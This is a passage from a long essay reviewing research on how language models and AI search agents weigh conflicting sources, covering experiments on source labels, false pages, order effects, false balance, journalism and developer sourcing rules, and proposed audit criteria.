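A website's name should also count for less once the model can judge the result itself. In Song and colleagues' data, the websites that models preferred did tend to return more suitable results, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 among the 20 most common websites. An agent that knew only the web address would therefore do well to prefer them. But an agent has better information if it can read in the excerpts that only the hotel from the less preferred website has the sea view. If it still picks the other hotel because of the website's name, it is acting on a prejudice, even though the preference is accurate on average.

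For the same reason, deleting all the names would be a mistake. Dai and colleagues point out that names help to separate reputable journalism from unverified sources, and that a model without them might be more vulnerable to misinformation. A reader can't tell from the text of a news report whether the reporter spoke to three witnesses, so the outlet's record is some of the best evidence available, at least until there is another account to compare with the report.

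Ranking sources by type also doesn't distinguish an official's expertise from an official's stake in the matter. If tenants say that a housing department's inspectors never came, a model that ranks government above individuals will tend to favour the department on a question where its word deserves the least trust. Schuster and colleagues similarly note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalized people are sometimes more credible than the official account, though they think trust in institutions is generally good.

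On a question of values, such as whether voting should be compulsory, the source's name is not evidence of which answer is right. It is still worth reporting so that readers know whose view it is.

The effect of political leaning is the hardest to isolate, because swapping a left-leaning outlet's name for a right-leaning one may also change the model's estimate of the article's accuracy. Like the audits, these experiments therefore don't show whether the lean is a political bias or a by-product of preferring careful outlets. A better test would swap the names of outlets with equally good records for accuracy but different politics.

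## Experiments on retrieved content: what moves the conclusion

The experiments on source labels kept the text the same and changed the source named on it. Other researchers have left the names off, changed the pages themselves or the mix of pages, and recorded whether the model's answer changed.

### Relevance and marks of care

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran a test that several later studies build on. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages supporting each answer. From each page they kept the passage that best matched the question, without the page's URL or date. They tested five models. The set they used for Meta's LLaMA-2 Chat had 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

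The model read one passage arguing for yes and one arguing for no, and had to answer from those two alone. Each passage was paired with at least five opposing passages, and the model saw each pair in both orders. A passage's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model gave that passage's answer.

In every model except GPT-4, passages whose text was closer to the question won much more often. Readability and range of vocabulary made no difference. Wan and colleagues then had another model edit the passages. Adding scientific references, more information or a more objective tone generally had no effect on the win rate or lowered it, compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Opening with a statement that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although the statement contained no evidence.

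Favouring the more relevant page is often sensible, since an article about aspartame is better evidence on aspartame than one about sweeteners in general, but being swayed by the added opening sentence isn't. The result on references is harder to judge because a language model wrote the edits. The added references may not have corresponded to real studies, and the models being tested couldn't look them up. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the appearance of care didn't persuade these models, but weak evidence that they ignored real care.

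Newer models do respond to the substance of evidence, but not by the right amount. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol up to 16 short summaries of real experiments. As they added summaries, they asked the models for the probability that a hypothesis was true, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. They held back the experiment that had tested the hypothesis directly and used its result as the answer key.

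Supporting evidence raised the probabilities the models gave to hypotheses on average, and opposing evidence lowered them, but the changes were too large. Igoe and colleagues compared each change, measured in log odds, with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. A slope of 1 would mean the changes were the right size, but both models' slopes were below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, a model that moved from 50% to 80% should have moved only to 67%.

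Some of the errors resemble what Wan and colleagues found. Compared with an expert ranking of the evidence, all the models gave too much weight to indirect findings about the genetic variant in the hypothesis, and too little to findings about a different drug that works in the same way. One possible explanation is that the models treated a matching name as a sign of relevance.

### More pages, and false pages

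A real search usually returns more than two pages. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 contentious questions with an average of nine passages each, split almost evenly between yes and no. Four models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B, answered each question before and after reading the passages, and changed 10 to 22% of their answers.

A model could reasonably keep its answer when the evidence was split, so Naphade also gave the models only passages that opposed their initial answer. This reversed 63 to 68% of the answers, after one or two passages on average. The models kept the rest whatever they read. Paraphrases of a single opposing passage reversed more answers (70 to 77%). This is consistent with the repetition bias described earlier, but the paraphrases may have outnumbered the distinct passages, which averaged fewer than five per side.

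The support for Naphade's conclusion that larger models are less influenced by evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper reports an average shift of only 0.7 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B's probability of "yes", but the model reversed 12% of its answers. The 0.7 seems to be a net figure in which shifts towards yes and towards no cancel out. In a separate analysis of ten models, the shift fell from about 18 points at one billion parameters to 12 at 70 billion, a modest decline with a lot of scatter.

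These questions had no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether the models were right to resist. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) used 920 health questions with known answers, pairing each with one web page that answers it correctly and one that doesn't. On vaping, for example, one page warns of "popcorn lung" and the other calls vaping harmless. The table shows the percentage of right answers for three of the six small open models and the average for all six.

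| | No page | Correct page only | False page only | Both, correct first | Both, false first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 81.8 | 92.0 | 44.2 | 84.7 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5 | 95.2 | 56.2 | 91.1 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2 | 94.5 | 36.5 | 83.6 | 81.5 |
| Average of six | 82.4 | 91.6 | 42.5 | 82.5 | 71.4 |

On average, a single false page overturned at least 48% of the answers the models had got right on their own, and a single correct page fixed at least 52% of those they had got wrong. These are minimums calculated from the averages, but they suggest that false pages changed the models' answers about as readily as correct ones did. Being more accurate without a page didn't protect models much against false ones. Qwen3.5-9B was the most accurate without a page but the second least accurate after reading a false one.

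Wang and colleagues varied the number of pages supporting each answer, using questions like the one about Michael Jordan's birth year, where two answers can both be right. A response counted as correct only if it included every right answer and no false one. When Llama 3.3 70B received one page for one right answer and between one and three for the other, its score fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew, because it became more likely to leave out the answer with only one page. The score fell by 46% when each right answer had one page and the researchers added up to three pages promoting a false one.

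Models can answer less accurately after reading conflicting documents than without searching. On another set of questions, where some of the documents were false, GPT-4o mini got 31% right with no documents and 21% with them. Wang and colleagues raised the score with documents to 38.5% by giving each document to a separate copy of the model and having the copies debate. This method also reduced the loss in accuracy when some answers had more supporting documents than others, presumably because a copy still argued for an answer that only one document supported. But copies also argued for false documents, and the method's accuracy fell as the number of false documents increased.

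### The order of the pages

In Han and colleagues' experiment, reversing the order of the two health pages changed 11 to 25% of the answers. All six models were more accurate with the correct page first. When the false page came first, Phi-4 lost 19 percentage points of accuracy and Qwen3.5-9B lost only two. But every model changed at least 11.4% of its answers, so most of Qwen3.5-9B's gains and losses must have cancelled out. Measuring only accuracy would therefore have missed most of the effect of order on that model.

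The effect is often smaller, and it can go the other way. In Naphade's test, Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer if the passage supporting that answer came first. By contrast, *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) reports that models consistently relied more on whichever assertion came right before the question. That study set a user's claim against a document's, which may explain the difference. A developer therefore can't correct for order by always putting the best page first. Asking the question with the sources in both orders would at least show which answers depend on the order.

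Reasoning may slightly reduce a model's bias towards early evidence. When Igoe and colleagues let Qwen3 30B reason before stating a probability, this bias shrank by about half a deciban, enough to move a 50% probability by roughly three percentage points.

### The wording of the query

A model that searches for "aspartame dangers" might find different evidence from one that searches for "aspartame safety". *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) tested the effect of slanted search text using 500 claims. For each claim, the researchers generated three versions of an imaginary fact-check, one positive, one negative and one objective, and used each to search for real documents. In the combined results of two of these versions, 44 to 58% of the documents came from only one of them. The documents that both versions found were also ranked differently.

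The verdicts changed much less than the documents did. The study takes this as a sign that the final judgement is fairly robust to changes in the evidence. That may be right, but the documents unique to each version could also have contained much the same facts, or the model could have relied on what it already knew. Of these two alternatives, only the overlap in facts would be reassuring about search.

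Wan and colleagues noticed something similar when they collected their passages. Searching for a statement and for its opposite returned many of the same pages, and a search for "aspartame is safe" also found pages arguing that it isn't. So a slanted query doesn't necessarily produce slanted evidence, at least where both sides use the same words. The slant could matter more where they use different words, as with "estate tax" and "death tax".

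### Is search the limit?

If models answer badly because they find the wrong pages, better search should help more than better reasoning. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They asked 15 models to rate political claims on the six-step scale used by the American fact-checking organization PolitiFact, which runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The main comparison used 6,137 claims. They scored the models by macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives each of the six ratings equal weight.

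Without search, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Some reasoning models did better, but by only 0.06 on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but lowered the Gemini models' scores. The GPT models linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in about 45% of their answers, while the Gemini models almost never gave a link.

DeVerna and colleagues then gave every model summaries of the PolitiFact articles most similar to the claim. With six summaries, the right article was among them 98% of the time. Scores rose by an average of 233%, and GPT-4o reached 0.90 with nine summaries. They conclude that models are limited mainly by whether they have the right information rather than by how they reason about it.

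The experiment doesn't support the second half of that conclusion, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. A model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying the rating, without weighing any evidence. Removing the verdicts from the summaries would have tested whether models can reach the same verdicts from the facts. Han and colleagues' results suggest that access to a correct source isn't enough, since their models still gave the wrong answer 17 to 29% of the time when given both a correct page and a false one.

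The study shows that search quality matters a great deal when someone has already checked the claim. The gap between GPT and Gemini also shows that search differs greatly between products, though all of these models date from early 2025 or before. But no published verdict settles a question like whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Better search would give the model better studies on such a question, but the model would still have to weigh them.

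### How answers describe disagreement

Most of these experiments force the model to choose yes or no. Real answers can also report that sources disagree, and Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure how often they fail to. One language model splits an answer into separate claims and labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. Liu and colleagues then calculate two scores:

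- The count score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts.
- The ratio score is the average over all claims of c / (s + c), where s is the number of supporting documents and c the number of contradicting ones.

Lower scores are better on both measures. If three documents support a claim and one contradicts it, the claim counts as conflicting and its ratio is 0.25. Documents that support only part of a claim count as supporting it, so an answer can lower its score by including the exceptions. For example, "everyone should be vaccinated" conflicts with a page about severe allergies, but "most people should be vaccinated, with exceptions for some allergies" doesn't.

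Liu and colleagues tested whether instructions help. They took 100 of Wan and colleagues' questions and had three models use conflicting passages to write a three-paragraph report on the subject of each question. One prompt just asked for the report, another asked the model to be cautious and include all perspectives, and a third gave detailed rules on hedging and attribution. The table shows the count score as a percentage.

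| Model | Plain prompt | Balanced prompt | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.3 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.7 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9 | 52.0 | 55.8 |

The prompts barely changed the scores, and Qwen's got worse under the detailed rules. This may be partly due to the metric, and not just another failure of prompting. If a report says "one study found a risk, and another found none", the model that extracts the claims may split the sentence in two. Each half then conflicts with a document, so a balanced sentence counts as two one-sided claims. Liu and colleagues suggest this may explain why the detailed rules didn't help. Human readers would need to rate the same reports to show whether the instructions failed.

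Telling models which of their claims conflicted with the retrieved documents improved accuracy more than a general instruction to attend to the evidence. Four models took a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions with ten Google results, were told about the conflicts, and answered again. Their accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. The feedback could also mislead. One model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several documents said that chewing was illegal too.

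ConflictScore treats every document as equally reliable, which is a serious problem on settled questions. Suppose nine pages say humans are the main cause of recent warming and one says the sun is. An answer that states the consensus gets the worst possible count score, because one page contradicts it. An answer saying that sources disagree about the cause could get a perfect score, because every page supports some part of it. Training a model to minimize this score would risk teaching it false balance.

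The right response therefore depends on why the documents conflict. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, have a model identify the reason before it answers. The model assesses each document, then classifies the whole set as showing no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions or research results, outdated information, or misinformation. It should summarize both sides when research conflicts, correct misinformation, and decline to answer if the documents can't support any answer.

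Mishra and colleagues trained four open models on 862 examples of this procedure and tested them on 736 others. The models improved most at choosing when to decline. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and unnecessary refusals, the trained models scored at least 0.83. The untrained models scored at most 0.43, even with almost 2,000 words of instructions.

The training did less to improve how answers handled disagreement. Depending on the model and the prompt, 66 to 81% of answers followed the policy for their type of conflict before training, and 77 to 82% did afterwards. Telling the trained models the correct type of conflict raised that share by only about one more percentage point. These percentages are less certain than the refusal scores, because the automated judges agreed only moderately with human reviewers on whether an answer followed the policy.

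### False balance and false certainty

False certainty, the opposite of false balance, means making an open question look settled. So far, the evidence that models do this is much stronger than the evidence that they produce false balance.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested directly for false balance by having users express scepticism about established science. The models' false-balance scores stayed near the bottom of the scale. None of the three models backed away from the consensus, and a Llama model asserted it almost three times as often under pressure. These results are reassuring about flattery, but they cover only pressure from users. A search agent also has to deal with contrarian pages, which may look like evidence.

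A model that insists on the consensus because a user sounds sceptical is also responding to the wrong thing. This produces a good answer about the causes of warming, but it could lead the model to claim a consensus among economists on the minimum wage that doesn't exist.

Wang and colleagues' experiments show that a model can present claims from false pages as if they were as credible as claims from true ones. When Llama 3.3 70B used the debate method on their mixed set of documents, about a third of the answers it listed were wrong. This resembles false balance, because the model presents an invented birth year beside the real ones. But the questions were about simple facts, so the experiments don't show whether a model would present a fringe view of climate science as a serious rival to the consensus.

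Models showed false certainty in several of the studies. Three of Mishra and colleagues' untrained models, when given worked examples of how to reason, declined only 32 to 85 of the 128 questions that their documents couldn't answer. When prompted instead to take notes on each document first, the models declined none. Most models in the Sarah Kim experiment were also reluctant to leave a conflict unresolved.

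A model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In Han and colleagues' test, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 6 percentage points when models were given only the correct page and 46 when they were given only the false one, because accuracy fell sharply without a matching drop in confidence. When the researchers placed a correct page before the false one, four of the six models became more confident, even though the evidence now conflicted.

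Researchers should test the same model for both errors, hedging on settled questions and taking a side on disputed ones, because fixing one can easily cause the other. Adding "acknowledge all perspectives" to a prompt may improve an answer about the minimum wage but make one about vaccines and autism worse. A model that always hedges or always takes a side would avoid only one of these errors.

### What a fixed set of pages leaves out

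In nearly all these experiments, the researchers chose the pages and the model answered once. A search agent can look for more evidence when pages conflict, which would resolve some of the conflicts. In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, one passage describes the Florida panther's numbers as plummeting and another describes them as recovering. Both may have been accurate when published, but the researchers had removed the dates. An agent could look up the dates or find the latest count.

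Searching again can also make an early mistake worse. When a model is given a fixed set of pages, their order changes only how it weighs them, but in Xiao and colleagues' experiment the order also changed which studies the agents read.

Reading may shift a model's views even when the material doesn't address them. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) had models read at length or do research, and compared their stated political views before and after. Every model's views shifted. In Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifts persisted even after the researchers masked the topic-relevant information. If that also happens during live search, an agent's answer could depend partly on pages unrelated to the question, and removing the cited pages one at a time wouldn't reveal that influence.

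## What good sourcing would require, and who disagrees

An auditor needs a standard to judge a model's sourcing. Journalists and encyclopedia editors already have written rules. AI developers and the US government have added newer ones, but these mostly govern how an answer sounds and deal much less with sources than the older rules do.

### Rules for journalists and editors

Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, requires news to have "due impartiality". It defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme, so broadcasters don't have to give every view equal time or include every argument. The BBC's guidelines call this due weight, and allow a minority view less room than the prevailing consensus. According to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*, the edition that took effect in September 2025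 puts its impartiality section before its accuracy section. The order would matter only where the two conflict, which should rarely happen because due weight gives false claims very little room.

A British editor still has to judge how much weight is due. Wikipedia sets a more measurable standard, telling its editors to cover each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of how many members of the public hold it. A reliable source has a reputation for checking facts. Editors should rely mainly on secondary sources, such as reviews and news reports, and use primary documents only for plain statements of what they contain. The weight each view gets therefore depends almost entirely on which sources count as reliable, which volunteers decide by debating it among themselves.

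The Society of Professional Journalists' *Code of Ethics* (2014) focuses more on whom to seek out. American journalists who follow it use original sources when they can, label advocacy, give readers access to source material where appropriate, and seek "sources whose voices we seldom hear." The journalist decides how much space those voices should get.

RTDNA's *Code of Ethics*, written for American broadcast and digital journalists, recommends seeking opposing opinions to reach better conclusions that the journalist can explain and defend. Journalists can therefore use an opposing view to test their first answer without having to give it airtime. For example, a reporter could interview a climate contrarian for this purpose without quoting the interview.

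The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC wrote a set of rules specifically for AI assistants. The EBU's toolkit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), is based on more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists at 22 broadcasters assessed the answers in mid-2025 and found a significant problem in 45% of them. The EBU's study of the same name reports serious sourcing problems in a third. The products have changed since, but the list of problems is still useful.

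The toolkit describes 14 ways sourcing can fail, including irrelevant, outdated and invented sources. In one answer, Gemini supported a claim about Greenland by linking to a Gemini chat. Another entry covers partisan sources that the assistant cites without disclosing their affiliation. Under the separate heading of context, the toolkit treats false balance and false consensus as versions of the same failure, misleading the reader about how strong the opposing opinions are.

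Two of the entries are hard to satisfy together. An assistant fails if it cites a paywalled page, because the user can't check it, and it also fails if it presents one organization's reporting as another's. A model that finds the *Toronto Star*'s reporting on a free website can't avoid both just by choosing the right link. It could name the *Star* in the sentence and link to the free page. (The toolkit's authors work for broadcasters that want credit for their reporting. This is a reason to look for rules that suit publishers better than readers, though credit to the original reporter serves both.)

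### What developers and the US government ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends its models to behave. Under it, a model answering a factual question should use reliable sources and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. When a topic has several perspectives, the model should give the strongest arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support."

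This resembles due weight, but it combines acceptance and evidential support, which can differ. If a third of a country's public rejects human-caused warming, that view is fairly widely accepted there but has almost no evidential support. OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts or which sources are reliable.

OpenAI's sample answers also treat sources differently depending on the subject. In the one about SAT scores by ethnicity, the model searches the web and cites the College Board's annual report. The one about raising taxes on the wealthy makes the empirical claim that higher taxes can raise significant revenue, but it cites nothing and credits arguments to "some proponents" and "opponents". The samples may be simplified, but the EBU's evaluators would probably have marked the second one down.

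This text dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two later revisions, the most recent in August 2026, and neither entry mentions a change to the passages on sources.

Anthropic says Claude's constitution "both expresses and shapes who Claude is." Under it, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid false balance where the evidence is clear, and be sceptical of unreliable websites, though it has to judge for itself which websites are unreliable.

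Anthropic's work on political even-handedness concerns a model's answers, not its sources. According to Fortune (2025), the aim is for Claude to treat competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis." In the test, a model receives paired requests from opposite political sides, and another model grades the two responses. The scores reported in eWeek's *Anthropic* in late 2025 range from 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 66% for Llama 4, with Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% and GPT-5 at 89%. A model could get a perfect score even if it took both responses from one party's website, because the grader compares the responses only with each other.

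Graders also differ over what counts as even-handed. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 graded 250 of the prompts as a check. It sometimes passed a pair of responses when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) states the aim of "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced" responses for the 2026 midterms. The website AI Productivity reports that Claude searched the web for 92 to 95% of questions about midterm candidates in Anthropic's tests. That is reassuring, but the figures don't show what it searched for. In Miyazaki and Thompson's study of the Senate races, Claude searched for polls five times as often as for the candidates' positions.

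The US government sets conditions for the language models it buys. An executive order of July 2025 established two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told federal agencies how to apply them. Models must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts for them or can readily find out about them. Vendors that break the rules could lose their contracts (Axios, *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*, 2025). By May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) was describing these as principles agencies must enforce in their purchasing.

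Vought's memo mentions citations only once, as an option. Every agency must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, resources for users, and a way to send feedback. An agency that wants more may also ask about bias tests or features that make the model cite its sources. The memo doesn't cover national security systems or the products that private users see, and it expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

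None of these texts fully settles what a model should do when several sources disagree and each deserves some weight. At least four positions are defensible, and each draws on some part of the rules above.

### Weight by expertise and track record

Someone who asks about the minimum wage usually can't rerun the economists' regressions, and a search agent that has to answer within a minute usually won't rerun them either. The best shortcut available to both is the track record of each kind of source on the kind of claim in question. Relying on it keeps the number of sources from counting as evidence, so ten thousand blog posts about natural climate cycles weigh little against decades of measurements. Wikipedia and Ofcom come closest to this position.

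Critics worry that deference to experts closes questions too early, as happened with the origin of COVID-19. Defenders can answer that a low weight is not a ban and that weights should move with the evidence. I think the bigger difficulty is practical, because hardly anyone has the track records. Suppose an auditor wants to tell a source that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. After checking 100 claims from each, the standard error of the difference is

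√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.05

so the gap of 0.10 is only two standard errors. The auditor would need about 200 checked claims to compare two outlets on one subject, and more for the next subject.

Developers will therefore be tempted to use reputation as a substitute, although models in the experiments on source labels treated even invented newspapers, which had no record, as credible. Anyone who holds this position consistently would treat an unknown newspaper's reliability as unknown, and would accept that they can only guess how much weight many sources deserve.

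### Represent the range of public views

The contra dispute is a good argument for this position, because opposition to the aid faded from the *New York Times*'s opinion pages while most of the public still opposed it. Voters pay for policies and live under them, and officials and experts may share an interest in leaving out an objection. Polls also give a model a measure of public opinion that no single outlet controls. And if an answer leaves out a person's view, that person doesn't see the reply to it.

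A view's popularity is poor evidence about the climate. A model that gave views space in proportion to their public support would bring back false balance in any country where the public is split. The natural reply is to give the scientific finding and then report, as public opinion, how many people reject it.

That mostly works, but in Koehler's experiments, reading a comment from each side distorted readers' sense of how opinion was split, even when they had the exact figures. A paragraph arguing the public's case may therefore mislead readers, though a sentence stating what the public believes is probably harmless. So the position is strong on questions about what governments should do but weak on questions of cause and effect.

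### Let users choose their sources

Every rating of news outlets has critics who think it favours the other side, and a company that adopts one applies it to all its users. If users choose for themselves, they can see the choice and undo it, and one company's bias no longer affects everyone. Google already lets people mark preferred outlets, and Axios asks readers at the top of its stories to add it to theirs. The Model Spec lets users and developers replace the default balance with a viewpoint they prefer.

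However, a developer's choice isn't the user's. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who sets up a model to oppose affirmative action, and notes that the user may not know. In ChatGPT itself, third parties aren't allowed to introduce biases that would undermine people's ability to form informed opinions.

People may pick sources that agree with them and then mistake the model's fluent summary for the state of the evidence. Supporters of user choice can fairly say that people have always chosen their newspapers, and that a model can tell readers what their choice left out, which newspapers seldom do. But that defense works only if users know what they have chosen. A Japanese voter who selects *Akahata* because it is the Communist Party's paper does know, but a Michigan voter might select the *Kalamazoo Beacon* because it sounds like a local newspaper, without knowing what it is.

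Models also need a default for people who never open the settings. User choice can't determine that default, so supporters of this position need to rely on one of the others to set it.

### Go to primary documents first

Claims lose accuracy when they are retold, as happened in the notes of Nvidia's research system and in Baltimore news stories about the abandoned plan for listening devices on buses. A model that reads the transit agency's statement, the bill or the court ruling avoids the retellings in between. It can also read a 300-page ruling quickly, so relying on the press release is harder to justify for a model than for a reporter on deadline.

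Interested parties write many primary documents. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. The evaluator complained that the answer lacked crucial context because it left out the two constitutional changes in Putin's favour that his long tenure depended on. Copilot presented the White House's explanation of its tariff calculations as fact, although several economists had refuted it. The EBU cites both cases as failures, and a model that relied only on primary documents could easily make the same mistakes.

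The usual answer, that reading primary sources first doesn't mean reading only them, is a good one. A White House document reliably shows what the White House claims, but it is poor evidence that the claim is true. Primary sources are less helpful when there are hundreds of them, because a model that reads three original studies of the minimum wage may have picked three unusual ones.

### Three questions, four answers

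The positions are easier to compare on the questions about warming, the minimum wage and compulsory voting.

| | Are humans the main cause of recent warming? | Does a higher minimum wage reduce employment? | Should voting be compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise and track record | Yes, with the basis for the scientific agreement and at most a sentence on dissent | Economists are divided, with the split and what the effect may depend on | What research shows about turnout, and no recommendation |
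| Range of public views | Yes according to scientists, followed by how the public divides | The economists' split, plus what workers, employers and voters think | The main arguments, with attention in proportion to public support |
| User's choice of sources | Whatever the chosen outlets report, ideally with a note if scientists disagree | The view of the chosen outlets, ideally with a note on what they left out | The case as the chosen outlets make it |
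| Primary documents first | Yes, from temperature records and studies that separate human from natural causes | The results of individual studies, with the place and the size of each increase | The laws, fines and turnout figures of countries that compel voting |

On warming, three of the positions lead to the same answer and differ only in what they add to it. The exception is user choice, where the answer depends on the outlets the user picks, and the user would learn only from the added note that scientists disagree with those outlets. On this question, a model shouldn't let the user's settings change the answer itself. OpenAI has a similar rule that the facts in an answer to an objective question stay the same however the user words the question.

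The positions on sourcing differ more when the question is about the minimum wage. A reader given only primary studies would learn a lot about places like Seattle or New Jersey, but not how economists in general interpret the evidence. A reader told only how economists are split wouldn't learn why they disagree. An answer could include both in a few sentences, so there is little reason to choose between them.

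Expertise helps least with compulsory voting. A political scientist knows more than a bus driver about how compulsion affects turnout, but has no more authority on whether the state may fine people for not voting. On that question, public support is a better guide than expertise to which arguments an answer should cover, as long as the model doesn't treat the more popular side as correct.

### Seven criteria

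An auditor can apply the following criteria without first taking a position on the disputed question, because each concerns something that appears in the answer or in the log of how the model produced it. The criteria come from failures in the earlier evidence. They should apply only to claims that would change the answer if they were wrong, since documenting every detail would make answers tiresome to read. The EBU's evaluators criticized Gemini for citing eight sources for a list of flu symptoms that one page could have covered.

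1. *Trace the claim to its origin.* The answer should credit whoever first reported, measured or argued something. Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" about articles that the Belgian broadcaster had taken almost entirely from news agencies. Models are able to do better. In the Canadian audit by Bridgman and Owen, only 28% of answers named any Canadian source in the text, but most named the outlet when the question asked for it.

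2. *Count independent origins.* Five reprints of one agency story are one piece of evidence. Schuster and colleagues found that all 13 of their models sided with a social media user's table over a government agency's once the user's table appeared twice.

3. *Identify interested parties.* In NewsGuard's election audit, about 81 answers cited partisan sites styled as local news, and one of them said so. The rule should cover people as well as websites. In an answer about Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that the person was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance. It should also cover a council whose own spending is in dispute.

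4. *Search for the best case against the first answer.* A model that has found evidence of job losses should run at least one search for the strongest evidence of no effect, and read what it finds. What an agent finds early steers its later reading, so one that never looks for the other side may not come across it. Even finding both sides isn't enough if the model then drops one. Copilot cited an article about a radio debate between two opposing views and reported only one of them.

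5. *State how the evidence or expert opinion is divided.* If a survey has measured the split, the answer should give the figures. If no such figures exist, it should describe the split in words and say what that description rests on. Paired quotations produce false balance when the evidence is lopsided, and a single study can produce false certainty when it isn't. A list of arguments for and against does not meet this criterion, because it leaves out how many informed people accept each side.

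6. *Include people directly affected where their testimony bears on the question.* Tenants know whether the housing inspectors came. They are less able to say how rent control affects a city's housing supply. The sourcing of ChatGPT's answers about British towns suggests that this criterion will be hard to meet, since council and government pages appeared in them far more often than local newspapers did.

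7. *Say what could not be opened.* If a paywall, a block or a bot check stopped the model from reading a page that could have changed the answer, the user should know. Otherwise missing evidence can look like negative evidence. When Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't.

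The first, second and fourth criteria cost the most because they require extra searches, and a company that pays for each search has a reason to skip them. The third and seventh cost less. A model often needs only one more page to find out who owns a website, and its log should already contain the failed downloads, at least those the software recognized as failures.

### Where the positions agree

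Supporters of all four positions could accept three of the criteria: tracing claims to their origin, identifying interested parties, and saying which sources the model could not open. Each gives the user information without requiring the model to judge its value. Someone who weighs sources by track record has to know whose record to look up, and someone who wants to choose their own sources has to know who is behind them. Readers who prefer primary documents want to know where a claim originated. Those who want public opinion represented fairly need to know if one side's websites were behind paywalls while the other's were open.

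Counting independent origins is almost as widely acceptable, but the rule should apply to evidence, not to the number of people who hold a view. If a thousand people picked up an opinion from the same radio host, a model that reports on public opinion should still count all of them.

The other three are contested. A user who asked for answers from two conservative magazines may resent a model that looks for a progressive rebuttal. A single line saying that other sources disagree would probably be a fair compromise. Supporters of expertise might object that searching for the best opposing case brings contrarian pages into an answer about global warming. That objection is weaker, because a model can use a page to test its answer without including it. The objection still has some force, because a single false page readily overturned right answers in Han and colleagues' experiment.

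The dispute over the fifth criterion is about whose disagreement an answer should report. Supporters of expertise would report how experts are divided, and supporters of public representation would add polls. Those who put primary documents first might prefer to describe the studies without reporting how many people take each side. An answer to an empirical question should first report how people who know the evidence are divided, and should include polls only if the user is asking about the politics. The case for including polls is stronger when the question is about values.

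Testimony is the hardest case. Supporters of expertise have reason to fear that one vivid story will outweigh a statistic, as the interview with the cruel prison guard did even for viewers who knew he was unusual. Supporters of public representation can reply that officials' records sometimes omit what the affected people saw. Each side is right about some questions, so auditors have to decide whether testimony bears on the one at hand. A café worker who lost a job after a wage increase may not know whether the increase was the reason. A person fined for not voting can describe what compulsory voting is like, which is relevant to whether a state should impose it. Auditors will disagree about cases in between, so they should report scores on the contested criteria separately. A reader who rejects one criterion can then still use the other scores.

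## An audit of a search agent's sourcing, step by step

An audit of sourcing should show which pages a search agent found, which it used and why it chose them. Researchers published methods for several parts of such an audit in 2025 and 2026, but none covers every step.

### What the published methods cover

In *DeepTRACE* (2025), Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues audited the finished answers of nine AI search and deep research products. They asked 303 questions, 168 of them debate questions from ProCon.org, and split each answer into statements. An AI grader then judged whether each listed source supported each statement. Most of the eight measures come from comparing these judgements with the answer's citations. Citation accuracy, for instance, is the share of citations whose source supports the statement it is cited for. Source necessity is the share of listed sources that belong to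 the smallest set supporting the same statements as the full list.

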